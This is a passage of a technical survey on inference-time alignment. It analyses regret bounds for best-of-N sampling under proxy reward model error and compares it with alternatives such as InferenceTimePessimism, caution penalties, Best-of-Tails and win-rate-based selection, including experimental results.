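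The bound is loose here because Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality only if the proxy's error on each answer is proportional to the factor by which best-of-N raises that answer's probability. The errors would have to sit almost entirely among the top-scoring 1/N of answers, whatever N is. The verifier's false acceptances are spread evenly over everything it accepts, so taking more draws doesn't make them more common among the answers selected. The term √(N·ε²_RM) is therefore a worst case over all proxies with a given mean squared error, rather than a forecast for a particular one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality and that their bounds may be conservative.

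### Examples that nearly reach the bound

For a proxy about which only the mean squared error is known, neither term can be improved much. Two kinds of example show this.

In the first kind, good answers are too rare for N draws to find reliably. Suppose a small group of answers is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the scores are correct. The language model returns an answer from the group with probability a, and the comparator does so with a larger probability b. Within the group and outside it, the comparator keeps the language model's proportions, so its coverage is at most b²/a + 1. The N draws include a member of the group with probability at most N·a, so every rule that returns one of the draws has a regret of at least b − N·a.

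For a coverage of 16, let a = b²/15 and b = 7.5/N. The regret is then at least 3.75/N, so a term proportional to C/N is unavoidable even with a perfect proxy. This doesn't contradict the better guarantee under uniform coverage, because the comparator's uniform coverage is b/a = 2N, which always exceeds the number of draws.

Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example with infinitely many answers. The language model returns answer i with probability 3/4^i, and the comparator returns it with probability 1/2^i up to some large i, so the ratio of the comparator's probability to the model's doubles with each answer. The comparator therefore resembles a policy tilted by the true reward. They use this example to show that any method with at most about 1/ε_RM draws can have a regret of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.

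The second kind of example, also from their paper, makes the proxy overrate one rare answer. It is built against a particular number of draws, K. For C = 16, the language model can give three answers:

- The best answer has probability 1/16 and true reward 1. Its proxy score is slightly too low, at 0.97 when ε_RM is 0.01.
- The overrated answer has probability 1/(2K) and true reward 1 − √(K·ε²_RM), but its proxy score is 1.
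- The ordinary answer has the remaining probability. Its true reward and proxy score are both 0.

The first two answers each contribute ε²_RM/2 to the mean squared error. The comparator always returns the best answer. Best-of-N returns the overrated one whenever it is among the draws, which happens at least 39% of the time when N = K. The regret is then at least 0.39·√(K·ε²_RM), so the second term of the upper bound also has the right order.

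Sriraman and Block point out that such constructions change the reward only on a small set of improbable answers, which barely affects win rate. A later section covers their alternative.

### The hard example depends on N

The table shows the regret of best-of-N at ε_RM = 0.01 when the overrated answer was designed against one value of N and the user chooses another.

| Example built against | Regret at N = 74 | Regret at N = 379 | Regret at N = 8,192 |
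|---|---|---|---|
| K = 74 | 0.039 | 0.079 | 0.086 |
| K = 379 | 0.026 | 0.077 | 0.195 |
| K = 8,192 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.356 |

In each row, regret rises with N but levels off at √(K·ε²_RM). A regret of 0.356 at 8,192 draws requires a fault that is both severe and rare, affecting one answer in 16,384. With that same proxy, 74 draws cause almost no regret. Regret doesn't keep growing as √N in any row because each row describes one fixed reward model, and the √N growth appears only if the reward model changes with N.

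Choosing N = 74 works well in all three rows, as the guarantee for C∞ = 16 predicts, so the overrated answer alone doesn't rule out a good universal choice of N. The rare good answers do rule it out, because they make regret high when N is small. For a coverage of at most 16 and ε_RM = 0.01, the regret from rare good answers is at least 3.75/N, and the regret from the overrated answer is at least 0.0039·√N. Both bounds equal 0.039 at N = 97. For any other N (of at least 8, so that b is a probability), one of the two examples has a higher regret.

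Huang and colleagues prove that for every N, there is an example with moderate coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of order ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the upper bound, so knowing C and ε_RM is not enough to choose an N that reaches the limit that applies to every method. Their own algorithm, described in the next section, reaches this limit up to a constant.

At realistic error levels, constants can hide the difference. The value of 0.039 for best-of-N is barely above the 0.0375 that every method can lose in the example with 16 equally likely answers. Best-of-N looks clearly worse only with a far more accurate proxy, such as one with ε_RM = 0.0001, where the corresponding values are 0.0018 and 0.0004.

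The theorem gives a bad example for every N, but the example can depend on N. Up to logarithmic factors, no single example is bad for every N, which can be proved by choosing N at random.

Let L = log(R_max/ε_RM), and let N be a random number that is at least n with probability √(C·L/n), for every n from C·L up to a cap of R²_max·L/ε²_RM. For any score threshold, let q be the share of reference answers that score above it.

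- By Cauchy–Schwarz, the comparator's answer scores above the threshold with probability at most √(C·q), and of course at most 1.
- N is at least L/q with that same probability, unless L/q exceeds the cap. Best-of-N then fails to find an answer above the threshold with probability at most e^(−L), which is ε_RM/R_max.

Averaged over the random N, best-of-N thus clears every threshold almost as often as the comparator does, so its expected proxy reward is almost as high. The shortfall, including the effect of the cap, is at most ε_RM + √(C·ε²_RM). Moving from true to proxy reward for the comparator costs another √(C·ε²_RM). The remaining cost is that best-of-N returns overrated answers, and it is at most ε_RM times the average of √N, which works out as

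√(C·L·ε²_RM)·(1 + ½·log(R²_max/(C·ε²_RM))).

The average regret is therefore of order √(C·ε²_RM), up to logarithmic factors. At least one value of N does as well as the average, so for every combination of language model, proxy and true reward, some N nearly achieves the best regret that any method can guarantee. Drawing N at random also comes close to this limit, and it requires no knowledge of the particular combination because the distribution of N depends only on C, ε_RM and R_max. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues applies to a fixed N.

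The random rule's bound is only modestly better than that of the best fixed N unless ε_RM is very small. With C = 16 and all constants included, the random rule's bound is 0.45 at ε_RM = 0.01, compared with 0.58 for the best fixed N. At ε_RM = 0.0001, the two bounds are 0.012 and 0.029. The random rule also occasionally takes many more draws, up to about 46,000 at ε_RM = 0.01.

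## Can a more cautious rule do better?

In best-of-N, a larger N widens the search for good answers but also increases reliance on the highest proxy scores. Huang and colleagues propose a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that controls these two effects separately. N determines only how much compute the rule uses, and a second parameter, β, determines how strongly the rule keeps its output close to the language model's distribution.

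### A penalty on coverage

The target of the rule is the policy π that maximises

Ĵ(π) − (β/2)·(C_π − 1),

where Ĵ is expected proxy reward and C_π is the coverage of π itself, so C_π − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of π from the language model.

To find the maximum, let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the multiplier of answer y. Over reference answers, Ĵ is then the average of w·r̂, C_π is the average of w², and w itself must average 1. Raising w(y) slightly gains r̂(y) and costs β·w(y), both in proportion to the answer's reference probability. At the optimum, r̂ − β·w must be the same for all answers that the policy can return, since otherwise shifting probability between two of them would help. Calling this common value τ gives

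π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (r̂(y) − τ)/β),

with τ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The policy never returns answers that score below the threshold τ. Above it, the multiplier grows only linearly with the score, whereas the tilted policy's multiplier grows exponentially.

For answers A, B and C from the first section, with correct scores and β = 0.05, the threshold is 0.095. A scores only 0.016, so its probability falls to zero. B becomes 1.4 times as likely as before and C 14.5 times, with probabilities of 28% and 72%. Expected true reward is 0.639, compared with 0.239 for best-of-4.

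When the proxy swaps the scores of B and C, the same β gives a policy that always returns B. Its true reward is 0.164, slightly below best-of-4's 0.178. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the scores are correct. It only discourages raising the probability of rare answers by a large factor, and B is not rare.

### From the formula to an algorithm

Sampling from π_β requires the threshold, which depends on the scores of all possible answers. The algorithm estimates it from a sample:

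1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β) over these N answers equals 1.
3. Go through N further draws, and accept each with probability max(0, r̂ − τ)/(R_max − τ).
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more draw from the language model if none is accepted.

Step 2 has a solution because the average falls continuously as τ rises. We can find τ in O(N log N) time by sorting the scores and testing each possible number of scores above the threshold. Like best-of-N, the procedure needs only samples and their scores.

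Step 2 also makes the rule behave differently from best-of-N at large N. It sets the threshold so that the amounts by which the N scores exceed it add up to Nβ. Because this total grows in proportion to N, the threshold settles at a fixed level, while the score of the best-of-N winner keeps rising towards the maximum.

Step 3 is rejection sampling with the parameter M = (R_max − τ)/β. No multiplier exceeds M, and a draw is accepted with probability about 1/M. The threshold τ is never below −β, so M is at most R_max/β + 1.

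### Why the guarantee does not worsen with N

Let C be the coverage of the comparator and C_β that of π_β. The regret of π_β splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π_β) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π_β)] + [Ĵ(π_β) − J(π_β)].

1. The proxy may underrate the comparator's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this costs at most √(C·ε²_RM).
2. The comparator may have a higher proxy reward than π_β. But π_β maximises the penalised objective, so the difference is at most (β/2)·(C − C_β).
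3. The proxy may overrate the answers that π_β returns, which costs at most √(C_β·ε²_RM).

In the analysis of best-of-N, the third cost became √(N·ε²_RM) and nothing offset it. Here the second part contains −(β/2)·C_β. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, which gives

√(C_β·ε²_RM) ≤ (β/2)·C_β + ε²_RM/(2β).

The terms with C_β cancel, and what remains is

regret ≤ √(C·ε²_RM) + β·C/2 + ε²_RM/(2β).

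The cancellation works because the penalty grows in proportion to coverage, while the possible overestimation grows only as the square root of coverage. Once coverage is large enough, the penalty exceeds the possible overestimation, however high the proxy scores are.

The bound is smallest at β = √(ε²_RM/C), where it equals 2·√(C·ε²_RM). Up to a constant factor, this matches the limit that applies to every method. For R_max = 1, ε_RM = 0.01 and C = 16, the best β is 0.0025. With constants dropped, as in the theorem, each of the three terms is 0.04. With the constants above, they add up to 0.08, compared with the previous section's bounds of 0.58 for the best fixed N and 0.45 for a random N.

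The value 0.08 applies to π_β itself. Huang and colleagues prove that estimating the threshold and sampling by rejection change the bound only by a constant factor once N is at least of order

(R_max/β)·log(R_max/(β·ε_RM)).

In the example, this is about 4,200 draws, ignoring constants. The same bound holds for any larger N, because N affects only how accurately the algorithm samples from a fixed target. The paper calls this property scaling-monotone. It applies to the guarantee and not to the result on every prompt, so if a small N happens to do better than the bound, performance can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

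The hard examples from the previous section show the difference. In the table, K is the number of draws the overrated answer was designed against, and the last column gives the regret of π_β.

| Example built against | Best-of-74 | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism, β = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 74 | 0.039 | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| K = 379 | 0.026 | 0.195 | 0.007 |
| K = 8,192 | 0.012 | 0.356 | 0.002 |

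The regret of π_β in this family is at most 0.024 for every K. It is below 0.01 in the family where good answers are rare and the scores are correct. No fixed N keeps the regret of best-of-N below 0.039 in both families.

The user must still choose β, and the ideal value depends on C and ε_RM, which are usually unknown. A β four times too large or too small raises the bound only from 0.08 to 0.125. A smaller β also takes more computation. At β = 0.000625, the required number of draws rises from about 4,200 to about 19,000.

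### The price in draws

The number of draws the cautious rule requires grows as √C·R_max/ε_RM, up to a logarithm, while the best N for best-of-N grows only as ε_RM^(−2/3). In the example, the cautious rule requires 4,200 draws, compared with 379 for best-of-N. With ε_RM = 0.0001, it would require about 800,000, compared with 13,000. The tighter guarantee is most valuable for very accurate proxies, but it also requires the most draws for them.

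Much of this sampling is unavoidable. The previous section noted that any method with fewer than about 1/ε_RM draws can have a regret of order 1/N, so reaching a regret proportional to ε_RM takes at least about 1/ε_RM draws. That result doesn't address the factor √C, but the example with rare good answers does. In that example, any rule that returns one of its draws has a regret of at least (C − 1)/(4N), so a regret of √(C·ε²_RM) requires an N of order √C/ε_RM. For C = 16 and ε_RM = 0.01, the minimum is 94 draws.

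### Why not a KL penalty?

With a KL penalty instead, the optimum is the tilted policy, with multipliers exp(r̂/λ)/Z. Huang and colleagues raise two objections to it.

Rejection sampling can take far more draws under the KL penalty than under the chi-squared penalty. It needs about as many draws as the largest multiplier, which under the KL penalty is close to exp(R_max/λ) if almost all answers score near zero, because Z is then close to 1. To make the penalty 0.04 on a comparator with a KL divergence of log 16, the same as β·C in the example, λ must be 0.0144, and the worst-case number of draws is about 10^30. Under the chi-squared penalty, the largest multiplier is about 400.

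The other objection is that the KL penalty may be too weak even if sampling costs nothing. The paper cites an earlier proof that the tilted policy can miss the optimal guarantee for every λ. A small example illustrates how:

- A good answer has probability 1/16, and both its true reward and its proxy score are 0.5.
- A worthless answer has probability 1/10,000 and a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives it a score of 1.
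- All other answers have a true reward and a proxy score of 0.

The mean squared error is again 0.0001, and a comparator that always returns the good answer has a coverage of 16. A low λ makes the tilted policy almost always return the worthless answer, and a high λ leaves too much probability on the ordinary ones. Even the best λ for this example gives a regret of 0.118, while pessimism with β = 0.0025 gives 0.011. Best-of-74 has a slightly lower regret of 0.008, but best-of-8,192 has a regret of 0.28.

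### Experiments with InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and drew random subsets from them to simulate different values of N. The prompts came from GSM8K, from the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and from MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Four reward models, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, scored the answers. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct.

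The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, at N = 8,192. Each entry is the change in accuracy compared with a single draw, which the paper calls "% lift". This must be a relative change, because it reaches +133% for another model and accuracy can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

| Task and rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
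|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61% | +4.10% | +12.12% | +13.12% |
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.87% | +5.61% | +12.03% | +12.44% |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61% | +7.57% | +25.41% | +16.20% |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.71% | +14.29% | +24.48% | +21.12% |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.32% | +15.36% | +41.74% | +21.72% |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.41% | +18.36% | +41.47% | +26.72% |

Pessimism clearly helps on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N does worse than no selection. With the two strongest reward models on GSM8K, best-of-N does slightly better than pessimism. The standard errors are about one percentage point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

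The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the paper reports pessimism at its best β but best-of-N at a fixed N of 8,192. A user who tuned N could avoid most of the decline, and the paper says that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs similarly to pessimism. The evidence that pessimism prevents losses at large N is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reaches a higher peak.

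Huang and colleagues attribute the small gaps to pass-or-fail rewards, for which C equals C∞ and best-of-N already has a near-optimal guarantee. But this requires N to be close to C∞·log(R_max/ε_RM), and 8,192 is usually far above that. A plot in the paper's appendix suggests a better explanation for the strong reward models. On one GSM8K prompt, ArmoRM scored every wrong answer below the best-scoring correct one. If that is typical, best-of-N with this scorer improves as N grows, and a penalty can only hurt. Results for Mistral-7B, another small model, fit this explanation. With ArmoRM on GSM8K, best-of-N raised accuracy by 63.69%, while pessimism raised it by only 53.19%.

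The accuracy of pessimism was essentially monotone in N, as the theory predicts, except for a small dip at low values of β. The researchers attribute the dip to their implementation, which returned the best-of-N answer instead of another random draw when rejection sampling accepted nothing. They also used the same draws to estimate the threshold and to sample from, whereas the theorem assumes fresh ones.

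### Penalising unusual answers

InferenceTimePessimism treats two answers with the same proxy score identically, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with the work on pessimism, argues that this is too conservative. It proposes lowering the scores of individual answers that look unlike those the reward model scores reliably.

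The method, called caution, reverses an idea from reinforcement learning. Curiosity methods train a network to predict some feature of the situations an agent has encountered and reward the agent for visiting places where the prediction fails. Caution uses the same prediction error as a penalty:

1. Take an internal layer of the reward model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers.
2. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce these numbers for ordinary answers sampled from the language model. This requires prompts but no labels.
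3. For each of N new answers, let u(y) be the squared difference between the predictor's output and the reward model's layer.
4. Return the answer with the highest r̂(y) − c·u(y), where c sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing u takes about as much compute as computing r̂. The last step is ordinary best-of-N with a different proxy, so the KL bound and the quantile identity from earlier sections still apply. For the same reason, the cautious rule isn't guaranteed to be scaling-monotone. Whether true reward falls at large N depends on the quality of the answers with the highest adjusted scores.

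### A linear model of caution

The paper proves that caution helps in a simplified model. Each answer is a normally distributed vector of features. The true reward is a linear function of a few of these features, and the proxy is correct about those but may also respond to the irrelevant ones.

In this model, true reward and proxy reward are jointly normal, so best-of-N obtains a constant multiple of M_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. If the features are independent, the model generalizes the earlier proxy with independent normal error, for which the multiple was 1/√2. Under further conditions on the predictor, *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that caution's reward exceeds best-of-N's by at least a constant multiple of √(log N), and that the fraction of the best possible reward caution obtains tends to 1.

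Suppose, for example, that the features are independent, u is the squared length of the irrelevant part z of the feature vector, and the proxy adds the error e·z to the true reward for some fixed vector e. The adjusted error is then e·z − c·‖z‖², which never exceeds ‖e‖²/(4c), so irrelevant features can add only a bounded amount to the adjusted score. The highest true reward among N draws grows without limit as N increases, so for large N nearly all of the winner's adjusted score comes from true reward.

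The theorem shows that the more cautious rule obtains a higher share of the available reward, in a model that the paper describes as a simplified abstraction. It does not show that caution prevents overoptimisation, because overoptimisation does not occur in this model. The reward is a constant multiple of M_N, so it never rises and then falls as N grows.

### How caution performed

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with the OASST reward model, the weakest scorer in the table above. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions and tested the cautious rule on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the highest accuracy over all N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

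| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Lowest prediction error | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduces the loss at large N, but the combined score still falls by 1.5 points on GSM8K and by 7.5 on BigBench-Hard. The paper's text reports a 15.5% gain over the final accuracy of best-of-N on GSM8K, which compares caution's peak with best-of-N's accuracy at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the relative gain is about 13%.

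Surprisingly, ignoring the reward model's score and returning the most typical answer (second row) beats the combination on both harder tasks and comes close to it on GSM8K. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers rather than from correcting the reward model's errors. One of the paper's examples suggests how this could work. Of 1,000 answers to an arithmetic question, the reward model's top choice was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. Preferring typical answers helps when the language model's usual format and reasoning are sound, but it would also penalize correct answers that are unusual.

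The choice of features to predict also matters. When the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own layer, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at its best weight. Larger predictors halved the training error but scored 78% to 80% at N = 512, while smaller ones scored 81% to 82%. The paper's explanation is that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so those answers are no longer penalised.

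These results come from one language model, and the main table uses one weak reward model and three resampled runs. That table compares caution with ordinary best-of-N but not with InferenceTimePessimism, so it does not test the criticism that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative.

### Choosing the degree of caution for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues accept that best-of-N can rely too heavily on the proxy for some prompts and that pessimism can be too conservative for others. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, chooses between the two based on how the proxy scores are distributed near the top.

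The paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the share of answers within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). At κ = 4, 56% of answers score above 0.9, which the paper calls a heavy tail. At κ = 0.25, only one answer in 10,000 does, which it calls a light tail. A heavy tail here means that many answers score near the maximum, which is unrelated to the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

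The average score in this model is κ/(1+κ). At κ = 4, a random answer scores 0.8 on average, so selection can add at most 0.2 to the proxy reward, and there is little reason to take risks. At κ = 0.25, the average is 0.2 and selection can add up to 0.8, but only if the rule strongly favours the rare high scores. Hsu and colleagues reach a matching conclusion from upper bounds on regret, favouring caution when many answers score near the maximum and optimism when few do.

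To estimate κ, they use the Hill estimator, a standard tool from the statistics of extremes. It takes the K highest of the N scores and averages

log((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i)))

over i = 1, …, K, where r_(i) is the i-th highest score. Under the assumed model, each of these logarithms behaves like a draw from an exponential distribution with mean κ, so the average estimates κ with a relative error of about 1/√K. The paper sets K to √N. The error is then about 18% at N = 1,024 and 38% at N = 50, and the researchers themselves warn of noisy estimates below 50 draws.

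The estimate determines the order α of a Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties that includes KL divergence (in the limit α → 1) and chi-squared divergence (α = 2):

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

The constant κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts. The rule then picks one of the N draws at random, giving an answer with score r the weight

(1 + (α−1)·r/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

For example, when λ = 0.1 and α is near 1, an answer that scores 1 is 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.8. The factor falls to 1.44 at α = 1.5 and 1.22 at α = 2.

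In experiments with three language models, the same four reward models and up to 1,024 draws, the true reward from best-of-N often fell at large N, and the true reward from pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimism without later declining. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, but the "true" reward there came from another reward model.

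Several features of the theory weaken this conclusion. The regret bound behind the comparison includes a term equal to √(C−1) times the typical size of the proxy scores, which remains even if the proxy is perfect. With a coverage of C = 16 and a typical score of 0.5, this term alone is 1.9, almost twice the largest possible regret. The paper also compares the two penalties at the same λ, although the same λ makes one rule far more aggressive than the other.

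The formula for pessimism also differs from that of Huang and colleagues. At α = 2, the weight above is 1 + r/λ, with no threshold adapted to the prompt. However small λ is, this rule can multiply an answer's probability by at most the inverse of the average score, which is a factor of two if the average is 0.5. InferenceTimePessimism can concentrate on the top few answers by lowering β. The paper introduces its pessimistic baseline with an even simpler weight, r/λ, where λ cancels out after normalisation. The early levelling-off may therefore reflect this simplification more than pessimism itself.

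Scores alone are also not enough to determine how accurate the proxy is, so Best-of-Tails would use the same α for a perfect reward model and a useless one with the same distribution of scores. Because κ₀ is the median over prompts, about half of all prompts get an α above 1.5 however accurate the proxy is. The experiments suggest that crowding near the top of the score distribution coincides with unreliable scores often enough to be useful, but the theory does not guarantee this.

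### When caution leaves nothing to choose

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a setting where the learner isn't given a proxy reward. Every answer is either good or bad, and the true reward function belongs to a known class of functions. The learner sees training prompts, each with k answers marked good or bad, and must pick a good answer from k candidates for a new prompt. The language model gives a good answer with probability at least γ, so (1/γ)·log(1/ε) candidates include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, 23 candidates are enough.

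Here, a pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that agrees with the training data and labels at least one of the current candidates good. It accepts an answer only if all of those functions label it good.

Pessimism works in some classes where other approaches fail. Suppose the possible answers to each prompt are numbered, and those up to an unknown cut-off are good. The cut-off for a new prompt can't be learned from the training data, so a pass-or-fail reward function learned in advance is unreliable on that prompt. But if at least one candidate is good, the lowest-numbered candidate must be good, and pessimism picks it.

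The counterexample has only two possible answers to each prompt, a and b. On every prompt except one, a is certain to be good, and b may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, which is unknown, the roles are reversed. Suppose a prompt did not appear in training and both answers are among the candidates. Only a is good under some of the remaining reward functions, while only b is good under others, for which this prompt is the exception. No answer is good under all of them, so a pessimistic rule has no basis for choosing either.

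Yet Best-of-N with a proxy that prefers *a* would do almost perfectly on this problem. Always returning *a* when it is available can fail on at most one prompt, and if that prompt is common, it will probably appear in the training data. Considering the worst case for each answer separately ignores the fact that *a* is almost always at least as good as *b*.

This result is consistent with the theorem for InferenceTimePessimism. That theorem assumes a proxy with a small mean squared error, and the algorithm limits the output distribution instead of giving each answer its lowest possible score. The result also does not apply directly to the caution method, because the failure requires scores so pessimistic that all candidates tie at the lowest score. The caution method subtracts the same penalty from two equally unusual answers, which leaves their order unchanged.

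Hanneke and colleagues instead learn to compare answers in pairs. At test time, they compare every candidate with every other and return the one with the most wins. If the comparisons between good and bad answers are all correct and B candidates are bad, each good answer wins at least B times and each bad one at most B − 1 times, so the winner is good. Comparisons between two good or two bad answers don't matter. They prove that a class of reward functions is learnable in this sense exactly when its "alignment dimension" is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs such that, however we choose which answer in each pair is good and which is bad, some function in the class matches all the choices. In the counterexample the dimension is 1, because b can be the only good answer on one prompt but never on two.

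## Does the verdict change under win rate?

Best-of-N with a fixed N falls short of the best possible guarantee on expected true reward. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithm under two different measures. They judge quality by win rate against a fresh answer from the language model, and they judge the proxy by how often it puts two answers in the right order. Block also co-wrote the paper with the less favourable verdict.

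### The case against squared error and expected reward

Rescaling the reward model's scores changes its squared error but not the answer that best-of-N selects. This is an objection to squared error, but not a decisive one on its own, because the expected-reward guarantee already allows for such rescaling.

The stronger objection concerns training data. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that answer y beats answer y′ to

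1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Nobody observes the true reward r directly. If one answer's reward is 10 higher than another's, it loses about one comparison in 22,000, so learning the size of the gap takes tens of thousands of comparisons, even though very few are needed to learn which answer is better. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true reward means anything beyond the order it gives, and call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct".

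### Pairwise error and the E_M divergence

A comparison of two answers has the value 1 if the first has the higher reward, 0 if it has the lower, and ½ if they tie. The pairwise error ε_pw takes two independent reference answers and averages the absolute difference between the comparison's value under the proxy and its value under the true reward. It is 0.25 for the earlier proxy with independent normal error and 0.001 for the one that overrates one answer in 1,000.

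A small squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error. Suppose 20% of answers are excellent and the rest differ only slightly from one another in quality. If the proxy randomly adds or subtracts an amount larger than those slight differences, it gets at least 16% of pairs wrong, even when that amount is tiny.

To compare the comparator with the language model, Sriraman and Block use the E_M divergence:

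E_M = average of max(0, π*/π_ref − M) over reference answers.

E_M is the total amount by which the comparator's probabilities for answers exceed M times their reference probabilities. However large an answer's ratio w is, it adds at most the comparator's probability of that answer. For example, the first section's comparator with a coverage of 101, which returns a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, has an E_16 of just under 0.01. In general, E_M is at most C/(4M), because (w − 2M)² ≥ 0 implies w − M ≤ w²/(4M).

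### The upper bound

The proof relies on a lemma that bounds the gap between the true win rate and the proxy win rate, which is the win rate when the proxy decides each comparison. For a policy π, this gap is at most the average disagreement on pairs, with each pair weighted by the ratio π/π_ref of its first answer. The part of the ratio up to M contributes at most M·ε_pw. The rest contributes at most E_M(π), since the disagreement on a pair never exceeds 1.

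The regret then splits into three parts:

1. Replace the comparator with the closest policy whose ratio to π_ref never exceeds M. The total variation distance between the two is exactly E_M, so this costs at most E_M in win rate. Letting the proxy judge the capped policy costs at most M·ε_pw more.
2. Compare the capped policy with best-of-N, still with the proxy as judge. Rejection sampling from N draws imitates the capped policy to within ½·e^(−N/M), and best-of-N does at least as well as any rule that picks from the same draws.
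3. Let the true reward judge best-of-N again. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the lemma gives a cost of at most N·ε_pw.

Together,

win-rate regret ≤ E_M + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·e^(−N/M).

The analyst can choose M freely. The theorem sets M = N/log(1/ε_pw), which reduces the last term to ε_pw/2, and states the bound as N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, without constants. The logarithm in the first term is unnecessary because the proof gives only (M + N)·ε_pw there.

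Suppose ε_pw = 0.001 and the comparator makes no answer more than 16 times as likely, so that E_16 = 0. The theorem's choice of M then corresponds to N = 110, and the regret is at most 0.016 + 0.110 + 0.0005, or about 0.13. With the extra logarithm, the bound would be about 0.76. The three-part bound is smallest at N = 55, where it is 0.087.

If scores never tie, a shorter argument gives a better bound. No policy with a ratio of at most M has a proxy win rate above 1 − 1/(2M), the win rate of a random answer from the top 1/M by score. Best-of-N has a proxy win rate of N/(N+1), which is at least as high once N reaches 2M − 1. The bound then has no exponential term, and at N = 31 it is 0.047.

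The bound is informative only for very accurate proxies. At ε_pw = 0.25 it is already above 1 at N = 4, even though the proxy with independent normal error has a win rate of about 92% at N = 100. Like the bound on expected reward, this bound assumes that the proxy's errors are concentrated among the answers that best-of-N favours.

### The matching lower bound

Sriraman and Block prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In their example, the proxy scores every answer 0. For a given method, A is chosen to be a set of answers with a total reference probability of 0.001 that the method returns at most 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. When comparing two answers, the proxy is wrong only if exactly one of them is in A, and its error is then one half, so ε_pw is just below 0.001.

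A comparator that makes A 16 times as likely returns an answer from A 1.6% of the time. With pass-or-fail rewards, win-rate regret is half the difference in the probability of returning a good answer, so here it is at least ½·(0.016 − 0.001) = 0.0075. In general, this lower bound is of order M·ε_pw, which matches the upper bound apart from constants and the logarithm. The theorem requires that no single answer has positive probability, which is a reasonable approximation for long texts.

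With tied scores, the logarithm in N is necessary after all. Suppose the scores are correct and one answer in 16 passes. A method that picks one of N draws then has a regret of at least ½·(15/16)^N against a comparator that always passes, which is 0.068 at N = 31 and 0.0004 at N = 110.

### Why the earlier hard example does little damage

Best-of-N looked worst in expected reward in the example built against 8,192 draws. The best answer has probability 1/16 and is worth 1, while ordinary answers are worth 0. In 39% of runs, best-of-8,192 returns a rare overrated answer worth about 0.095, which gives a regret of 0.356.

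Under win rate, the best answer beats a fresh reference answer 96.9% of the time, counting ties as half. The overrated answer wins 93.7% of the time, because it is worth 0.095 and almost every reference answer is worth 0. Best-of-N therefore loses only 39% of the 3.1-percentage-point gap between them, a regret of 0.012. The pairwise error is below one in 100,000, because the proxy misorders only pairs that contain both the best and the overrated answer.

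Sriraman and Block attribute this to the low probability of the overrated answer, but its rank also matters. If that answer were worse than the ordinary answers, its win rate would be almost zero and the regret would be about 0.38, so a rare, bad answer can still cause high regret for best-of-N under win rate.

### Picking at random from the top

A large N makes such damage likely, so Sriraman and Block propose a rule that limits it:

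1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Keep the N/M with the highest scores, rounding the number up and breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of these at random.

For N up to M, this is ordinary best-of-N. For larger N, it approximates a fixed policy that picks a random answer from the top 1/M by proxy score. That policy maximises expected proxy reward minus R_max·E_M(π), where R_max is the highest possible reward. The penalty is strong enough that raising an answer's probability above M times its reference value never improves this objective, so the best policy raises the highest-scoring answers to exactly that limit.

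The regret proof has the same structure as before, but the third part now costs M·ε_pw instead of N·ε_pw. The paper's bound, without constants, is

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

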